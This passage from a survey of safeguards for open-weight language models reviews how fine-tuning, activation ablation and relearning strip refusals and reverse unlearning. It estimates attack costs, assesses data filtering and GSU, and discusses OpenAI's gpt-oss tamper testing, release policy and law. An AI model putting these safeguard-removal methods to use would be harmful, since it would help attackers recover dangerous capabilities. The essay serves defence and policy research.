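A single attempt would succeed less often than the best-of-96 figures suggest. A variant picked at random succeeded on only 4% or 5% of the requests. But an attacker can first compare the variants on some test questions, as Kuo and colleagues did. One variant chosen this way succeeded on most requests in two of the three collections, and five together succeeded on 90% of the requests in HarmBench.

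TAR held up better. The attack raised the best-of-96 success rate from 5% to 26% on BeaverTails. On AdvBench the rate rose from 4% to either 62% or 68%, as the paper gives both figures. On HarmBench the paper gives both 33% and 77%, and the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of requests even without an attack, so that result is hard to interpret.

Kuo and colleagues trained both protected models themselves. They trained SEAM on a different dataset and for 2,000 steps rather than the 500 its designers used, so the designers' own models might do somewhat better or worse. Kuo and colleagues also propose an extra training stage that simulates the stronger attack. It lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%, but many of the attacks still worked.

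*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three open-weight models, likewise argues that tests of fine-tuning alone are incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

### From steps to dollars

Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps, and many others have failed within dozens. The defences that last longest also tend to make the model lose much of its knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

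Part of this gap comes from measuring some results in examples and others in steps. In batches of 32, one pass through 10,000 examples takes only about 313 steps, so a defence that survived it would have lasted several hundred steps, as in the outside tests. But TAR's original claim was already in steps, and that figure fell from 5,000 to hundreds.

For an attacker, the number of steps matters only because of the time and money they take. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". A rough calculation supports them on the money. The cost of a run is

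steps × hours per step × number of processors × price per processor-hour

Suppose a step on an 8-billion-parameter model takes five seconds on eight processors, the number that Tamirisa and colleagues used to train TAR. The figures for Llama 3 70B in *Badllama 3* imply a price of at most about $3.33 per processor-hour in 2024. Prices have changed since then, but the costs below would rise or fall in the same proportion:

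| Steps | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 minutes | $11 |
| 500 | 42 minutes | $19 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | $37 |
| 5,000 | 6 hours 57 minutes | $185 |

On these assumptions, an attacker could go from 500 steps, where TAR resists consistently, to 1,000, where it no longer does, for less than $20 extra. Even the 5,000 steps in the original claim would cost less than the $200 that Lermen and colleagues budgeted for their 2023 attack on Llama 2 70B. Each step probably takes less than the five seconds assumed here, and LoRA would need fewer processors.

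Searching for settings that work can cost more than the final run. Forty trials of 500 steps would cost about $740, and the attacker would also have to test all 40 models. A defence that works against most settings may therefore discourage an amateur more than one that only slows training. Casper and colleagues add that collecting harmful training data might also be an obstacle, though they consider it unclear how serious it would be. But only one person has to do this work, because they can publish the settings or the finished model for others to use.

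## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Most of the defences so far leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and try to stop an attacker from getting it out. A developer could instead keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. If an attacker removed this model's refusals, it would comply with harmful requests but lack the knowledge to fulfil them. The attacker would also have to supply that knowledge, which takes more data, more training and perhaps some expertise.

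The most direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer deletes text on a dangerous subject before training. The filtering is finished before anyone downloads the weights, so an attacker can't switch it off.

### Filtering the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered so that the models would know little about biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for this knowledge, they used the biology questions in WMDP and 24,453 documents that WMDP's makers had collected on the same subjects.

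Their full filter has two stages:

1. A language model lists the key terms in the 24,453 documents, and a program searches all the training data for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training set. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass in this way.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, checks the rest and rejects those that it judges to be about the unwanted subjects.

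The keyword search takes very little computation and clears most of the data, so the classifier processes only the small remainder. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

One of the filtered models was trained without the classifier, so it lost every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining data. Another used the classifier only for the last part of training, which contained extra scientific and instructional text. In that part, filtering removed 4.96% of the documents, compared with the 9.36% that the keyword search alone would have removed. Both models therefore lost a lot of harmless text, but their scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

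Measuring what the models knew about the unwanted subjects was harder, because a model can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the options and instead compares the probabilities it gives to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

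### Trying to teach the model anyway

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents. Each run went through the documents twice, totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood this training, while the best earlier defences had lasted several hundred steps at most.

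They also fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text. The circuit-breaking models quickly recovered their knowledge of the unwanted biology, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the articles didn't teach that biology, the circuit-breaking models must still have had it in their weights, and the filtered models probably did not.

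Ten thousand steps are still not very expensive. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $113 at the $3.33 per processor-hour assumed earlier. All four runs also used the same learning rate, and the team acknowledges that other attacks would probably work better.

But the attacker needed far more text. The 100 examples that removed Llama 2's refusals came to about 17,000 words, while the documents in this attack contained roughly 150 million tokens.

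O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to teach. The false text made the models slightly slower to learn during an attack, but it often raised their test scores before any attack. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

### When the information is in the prompt

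A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

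An attacker could connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can do this could also search without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact, but less convincing for a beginner who needs help finding, combining and understanding many papers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI has found that web browsing substantially improves its models' results on tests of biological risk.

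### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents wastes useful text, because a dangerous passage may be only a few lines long. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medicine out of the model but leave biology in, with medicine again serving as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier marked the medical tokens, and the most effective version of the method replaced each one with a placeholder. The model learned from the rest of the document as usual.

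They measured the effect as a slowdown. If a filtered model trained with computation C predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with C / s, the slowdown is s. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, s was about 30 when they filtered documents and more than 7,000 when they filtered tokens. This model scored around chance on two medical exams. The slowdown also grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most capable models are the most worrying.

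Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against some researchers' worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse to help with it. The filtering was also ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

However, even their largest model was very small by current standards. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models will need more thorough filtering. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might pick up a subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

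### Trying to remove knowledge after training

Retraining a large model on filtered data is very expensive, so many researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses the usual training step so that unwanted text becomes less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes unwanted answers less likely in a more controlled way. RMU disturbs the model's activations when the text is about the unwanted subject. Researchers usually add a loss term to protect the model's other abilities.

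Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should give no clue whether the year was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

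They tested this indirectly. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and asked about the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. The recovery rate is

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

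The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, when the model had learned the facts in pretraining and unlearning had done little damage to its other abilities. This figure slightly overstates the attacker's success, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which keeps roughly four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing and so still most of the knowledge.

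Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed only ten examples. They took these from the text that unlearning was supposed to leave alone, which did not overlap with the knowledge they were testing. They also tested DPO, a common training method, which they used to make the model refuse questions on the subject. On the WMDP biology questions, the original model scored 64.4%, and the protected ones scored as follows:

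| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU, a leading unlearning method, was easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely. Łucki and colleagues also brought the RMU model back to 64.7% without any training, by removing certain patterns from its activations, much as abliteration removes refusals.

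In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had models write their own answers to 70 WMDP questions and asked another language model to rate them from 1 to 10. After gradient ascent, the average rating was 1.27. Fine-tuning on general paragraphs based on public articles raised it to 6.2, close to the original model's rating, even though none of the paragraphs answered the questions directly. Some of this rise may come from recovered fluency, because gradient ascent can leave a model writing garbled text.

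Hu and colleagues had more mixed results with RMU. The model could again pick the right option in multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences correctly. In a small experiment with lists of names, they also found that fine-tuning worked much better when the new text was related to what the model had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic, and reports that breaking up the rigid structure of the unlearned text makes the knowledge harder to recover.

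### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar general abilities but no such cut. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models did about equally well.

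One likely reason is that halving the data is very different from removing it. Suppose 40 documents explain a fact. Halving them leaves about 20, which may be plenty for a large model. If a filter removes each document with probability 0.99, the chance that none remain is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The two models compared were also developed separately and may differ in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues gave all their models the same design and amount of training.

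Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins". But they add that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text either, since twice as much of it made so little difference.

Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend on the details of how the developer does it. These details are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it.

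### Which harms filtering can prevent

Filtering seems to work best for specialised technical knowledge. Other teams have removed toxic and generally harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one such family of models with fine-tuning, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant than the unfiltered ones.

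O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to obey. Relatively few documents describe a difficult laboratory method, and a model that has seen none of them is unlikely to work out the method. But a model can learn to insult someone or agree to a harmful request from ordinary text or a few fine-tuning examples, because neither requires rare facts. This explanation is still a hypothesis, though it fits the results so far.

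By this reasoning, filtering can't do much about fraud or harassment, which mainly require fluent writing.

Hacking is a harder case because much of the technical knowledge it requires is also useful for defence. A programmer fixing a security hole has to understand how someone could exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without making models worse at protecting systems.

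According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has worked for entire fields of science or engineering but not for narrower scientific topics, possibly because a model can infer some of the missing material from the rest of the field. Removing the whole field would prevent that but make the model less useful to students, doctors and researchers.

### Is harmful data really a bottleneck?

If a model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, the main defence is the difficulty of supplying it. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data could be a serious obstacle, and a bigger one than computation. They note that the WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to make and suggest that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than WMDP, which its makers designed to be fairly harmless.

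However, the $200,000 is a poor guide to an attacker's costs. It covers the test questions as well as the training documents, and many of the documents are published scientific papers, which an attacker would have to find and select but not write.

Expertise may be the larger obstacle. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. An expert could assemble such datasets, but needs the model's help less.

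An attacker may also not need the most dangerous material. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless substitute data closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between it and an unrestricted leading model, though harmful data worked better.

The bottleneck is therefore most likely to hold for rare and difficult subjects, against people working alone, and only until somebody shares a dataset or a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the harm it enables.

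### Making new knowledge harder to learn

A developer who expects attackers to find the data might try to make the model bad at learning from it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Earlier immunization methods mostly try to keep a model from using harmful abilities it already has, while GSU is also meant to keep it from acquiring new ones.

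GSU works on gates, the parts of a network's layers that control how strongly a signal passes through. If u is the input to a gate, its output is

φ(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u))

During fine-tuning, the slope of the loss for the weights leading into the gate is proportional to the slope of φ at u. This is 0.5 when u is 0, but only about −0.012 when u is −6. A training step then changes those weights about 40 times less, if everything else stays the same. The developer uses this as follows:

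1. Briefly fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject.
2. Find the gates whose inputs rose most, since an attacker's training will probably use many of the same gates.
3. Discard the copy and return to the original model.
4. Train the original to keep the inputs of those gates strongly negative on forbidden text, to avoid forbidden answers, and to preserve its other abilities.

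The third part matters because the temporary copy has learned some of the forbidden material. To keep a gate's input u negative, the training adds a penalty of max(0, u − τ)², which is zero once u falls below the negative threshold τ.

In the main test, the forbidden knowledge was a set of facts about 20 fictional authors, which the models had never seen. The developer and the attacker had either different questions about these authors or the same ones. The scores below show how much of the correct answers the researchers could extract after the attacker had gone through the data five times, so lower is better for the defender:

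| | No defence | GSU, different questions | GSU, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

A real developer won't have the attacker's exact data, so the middle column is more realistic. In that column, GSU gives a modest benefit at best, and it did not help Qwen3.5-9B, which is the largest model and learned by far the fastest.

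Li and colleagues also report the attacker's highest score at any checkpoint where the model kept at least 90% of its general ability. For Qwen3.5-9B, this was 96.1% with GSU, even when the developer had the attacker's exact questions, and 98.5% without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, when the developer's questions differed from the attacker's, it was 86.2% with GSU and 53.7% without it. The undefended Llama model may have lost too much general ability for its later checkpoints to count, but an attacker would still have ended up with a higher score from the protected one.

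The results on WMDP look better. Li and colleagues used GSU to remove knowledge the model already had, then tried to restore it by training on text from different documents. After 125 steps the model scored 34.1% on the biology questions, against 65.4% without a defence. But RMU did almost as well in the same test, at 34.8%. Łucki and colleagues had brought an RMU version of the same base model back to 61.6% with ten examples, so Li and colleagues' attack, which used a single, low learning rate of 0.000004, was probably too weak to show whether a defence was strong or fragile.

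The seal is also far from complete. In Qwen3.5-2B, GSU reduced the average slope of the chosen gates on forbidden text by only about 24%. In a separate experiment on the same model, Li and colleagues completely blocked learning through the 10% of channels in each layer that they expected to matter most, and the model still learned about three-quarters as much as before. Evidently, an attacker can still train the model through other parts of the network.

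## Release decisions, hosting rules and the law

No training method reliably stops an attacker who has the weights, and a developer can't recall or monitor a model once it is public. Much of the defence therefore depends on the decision to publish. Before release, the developer can still retrain the model, delay it or keep it on the company's own servers. After release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it.

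A published model also has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. A developer that published a model in 2022, when removing safety training was still fairly expensive, could not take it back after *Badllama 3* described much cheaper attacks in 2024.

This makes testing before release unusually valuable. Suppose a model has a serious hidden problem with probability p, and further testing would find it with probability q. Releasing the flawed model would do harm H, and the delay would cost D. Waiting is worthwhile if

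p × q × H > D

With p at 5% and q at 40%, H has to be more than 50 times D. A developer that keeps the weights can justify releasing sooner because it can withdraw the model when the problem shows up, so H covers only the harm before then.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss to do more safety testing, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker will change. Before release, they therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

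The assumed attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but still could not train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far richer than those in the 2023 experiments, who spent $200 or less.

The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of advanced science questions.

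For biology, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it several collections of specialist questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

For hacking, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string of text. The model had a command line and a browser, and they blocked websites that contained solutions.

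They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. High is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking a closed model. They also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

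On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. One test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 on it because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still below expert level at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

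Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved very little. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, which require many steps in sequence, every model failed every time unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

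Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability even after this training. OpenAI published the weights that August. The decision did not depend on the model's refusals, because OpenAI had assumed in its testing that attackers would remove them. People have since published hundreds of versions without refusals, so the risk from the release depends on whether OpenAI was right about how capable those versions could become.

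### What the test left open

The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw an early draft of the study with results for a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked for changes it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. One suggestion led to the training data with deliberate errors in protocols. Another led OpenAI to rerun a test called ProtocolQA, whose earlier version had overestimated the models' performance.

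METR was not satisfied with OpenAI's explanation of the threshold. METR said o3 had already beaten the experts on every biology test but ProtocolQA, one of four, which gave ProtocolQA a lot of weight in deciding whether a model counted as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them or its reasoning for them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was usually a little worse than o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

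The gap may have been small, since by the time of the study OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

METR's independence was also limited, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to the confidential draft.

METR points out that the threat model leaves out one plausible route to misuse. A biology company with more resources than the imagined attacker could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and release the new weights. An attacker could then start from those weights.

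Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of their tests also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that in 2025 a skilled team could not easily turn gpt-oss into something much more dangerous than o3, but weaker evidence about later attackers with better data and methods.

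### Who else runs such tests

Several organisations now recommend this kind of test. The UK AI Security Institute advises giving auditors full access to open-weight models so they can measure the worst capabilities that adversarial fine-tuning brings out. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes pre-release tests of how well a model resists abliteration.

A test of resistance shows how hard it is to remove a model's refusals, while a test like OpenAI's shows what the model can do once they are gone. The second test is probably more useful for a release decision, because cheap attacks have removed the refusals of nearly every model that researchers have tried them on.

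Casper and colleagues surveyed the technical reports of the ten organisations whose 2025 language models had the most downloads, along with reports on several image and video generators. They found a published tampering test only for gpt-oss, and none of the reports mentioned training to resist tampering or releasing the model in stages. Developers may do such work without publishing it.

That survey stops in October 2025. A year later, Meta announced a model with 816 billion parameters in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta says that it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in its own safety framework. The announcement doesn't mention a fine-tuning attack. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report, so the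 announcement alone doesn't show whether it ran such an attack.

Fine-tuning has repeatedly removed protections like additional safety training from other models. Muse Spark Open also comes with software support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Honest developers need these tools to adapt the model, but attackers can use them too.

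Outside researchers ran the $500 attack that removed nearly all refusals from Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model of 2026. Moonshot AI had already released the weights, so the findings could inform users and other developers but could not lead the company to withhold the model.

### Marginal risk

A release decision depends heavily on what attackers already have. Marginal risk is the difference that one release makes:

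marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, releasing another may add almost no risk, even if both models are dangerous. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little once the model was out. It found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

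Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it more dangerous, but did not do the same to the three rival open-weight models because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Comparing the fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that had no such training probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

If a whole industry judges releases by marginal risk, many small increases can add up to a large one, as Wallace and colleagues also recognise. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some measure of dangerous capability, experts think 80 would be disastrous, and each new release scores 4 points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little, yet the fifth release reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well, meaning the harm the model could enable regardless of what else is available.

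The estimated marginal risk of an open release also depends on whether closed models count among the tools attackers already have. A jailbroken closed model can sometimes give the same help as an open one, so counting closed models lowers the estimate. But the provider of a closed model can shut down the attacker's account or fix the weakness, and nobody can do either for a downloaded copy.

### The case for and against open release

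Open weights let businesses run a model cheaply and keep their data on their own machines. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports. Open weights also help safety research. Researchers needed the weights of the protected models to show that RepNoise and TAR were easier to break than their designers had claimed.

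The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite an estimate that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. But both figures are for older kinds of openness. As Özcan and colleagues say, there is little direct evidence about open-weight AI.

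The main argument against release is that one mistake could be permanent. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, because the models are improving quickly. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

If a competitor will soon release a similar model, a cautious developer gains little by withholding its own. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model might reach the public within about a year whatever any single developer does. But a year gives governments and companies time to fix software or prepare for new biological threats. If several leading developers held back, the delay could be much longer, because few organisations can train such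 models.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about how dangerous current models are and partly about whether other developers would follow if one held back. Many developers decide model by model whether to release the weights. Meta published Muse Spark Open but wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

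### Releasing a model in stages

Developers also have options between publishing the weights and keeping the model entirely to themselves. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

In the simplest version, staged access, the developer first offers the model to a small group of testers, then to more users through its own servers, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Until then, it can still improve the safeguards or decide not to publish. The method works best for finding problems that show up in ordinary use. But an attacker can wait for the weights, and publishing them is as irreversible as it would be in a sudden release.

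A developer can end a trial if testers use the model on its servers, but if it gives them the weights, any one of them can pass the file on. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online.

### Splitting or locking the model

In a split deployment, the user's machine runs some of the network's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. Nobody can use the complete model without the server, so the developer can monitor use and cut off an account. An attacker could still fine-tune the layers on their own machine, but would need the server every time they used the result.

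Speed is one obstacle, because each token of the answer requires an exchange between the two machines. If each exchange takes 0.05 seconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer than it would on one machine.

The other obstacle is that an attacker can steal the hidden layers by collecting their inputs and outputs and training replacements that behave the same way. Casper and colleagues say attackers can easily do this for small hidden parts of small models. Researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share of it that stays hidden. A developer that hides only a few layers may protect very little, while one that hides most of them is close to running an ordinary closed model.

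Hardware locking ties a model to approved processors, which check that they have permission to run a model before running it. In principle, they could reject a fine-tuned copy because its weights would differ from the approved ones. But hardware locking requires specialised, secure processors that many users don't have, and approving every legitimate change to a popular model would take a huge amount of work. Casper and colleagues think that hardware locking could help only in niche uses.

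A developer could also publish the weights under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with them without decrypting them. Users would have to send every input to the developer for encryption first, so the developer could refuse some inputs. Current software can do these calculations only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Muse Spark Open is thousands of times larger.

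None of the three technical methods gives users a model they can run and change without asking anyone, which is what they usually want from open weights. Casper and colleagues see these methods mainly as intermediate steps before a full release.

### Hosting sites and the companies that run models

Once a model's weights are public, the remaining measures have to target the people who change, share or use them. Most people get models from a few large sites, so one site's rules can affect many users. Hugging Face has banned at least one model trained for harm, but it hosts thousands of models modified to remove refusals.

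The site would have difficulty enforcing a stricter rule. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their policies, and that thousands of models may arrive in a day. If a site received 1,000 models a day and asked each the 313 questions in StrongREJECT, it would have to generate and grade 313,000 answers daily.

Test results would not show whether a model breaks a rule against models made for crime. A high score shows that the model complies with harmful requests, but criminals, novelists and security researchers all use such models. The rule depends on the uploader's purpose, which the weights may not reveal. An uploader could easily get a fraud model past a check of its description by calling it a writing assistant.

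Removal doesn't affect models that their makers never upload or copies that people have already downloaded, and anybody who has a copy can post it elsewhere. It probably still reduces harm from casual users, who would have to search harder and trust an unfamiliar source.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point suggests extending duties to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers. This could matter more for very large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Seven inference providers offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. They could refuse to run altered versions and watch for misuse, as the developer of a closed model does.

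But Meta also says that the model runs on two desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. An attacker can therefore avoid the inference providers, though probably not cheaply. Many smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. Özcan and colleagues say such terms are often hard to enforce, and give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a company it can identify, but does little to deter a criminal who has already decided to break the law.

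### Tracing where a model came from

Investigators who find a harmful model may want to know which published model it started from and who changed it. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of tools for this.

A watermark is a mark the developer puts in a model before release. Some watermarks depend on the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, so a user can remove them by running different software. Others are part of the weights, either as an unusual response to a secret prompt or as a faint pattern in the numbers. These last longer, but an open attacker can fine-tune the model, compress it or merge it with another model, and any of these can make the mark undetectable.

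Heritage inference works without a mark because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so two models with a common ancestor remain similar enough for a statistical test to detect. One test takes little computation, but checking a whole site requires a great many. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Comparing every pair would take about 20 billion tests, and comparing each model with just 50 likely ancestors would take 10 million. The methods also work less well on models that combine several parents, models that learned by imitating another model's answers, and models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised.

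A proof of training is a cryptographic record that shows how a developer trained a model, for example that the developer left out certain data. It could reassure a company worried about backdoors in a model it downloaded. For large models, producing the proof currently takes far too much computation. An attacker who needs no stealth has no reason to produce one, because nobody else has to trust the model.

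All these tools need a suspicious model or at least some of its output. They can help the police link a criminal service to the person who published the model it uses. If the attacker keeps the model private, the police usually have nothing to trace.

### What the law can reach

The law could regulate developers before release, people who modify a model, or people who use the result. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding which advanced models a developer may publish. The EU had gone furthest, with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users. The United States had no binding rules specifically for developing or releasing such models.

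The EU's AI Act also has rules for people who modify a general-purpose model, but these rules will hardly ever apply to a harmful fine-tuning attack. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a modifier normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

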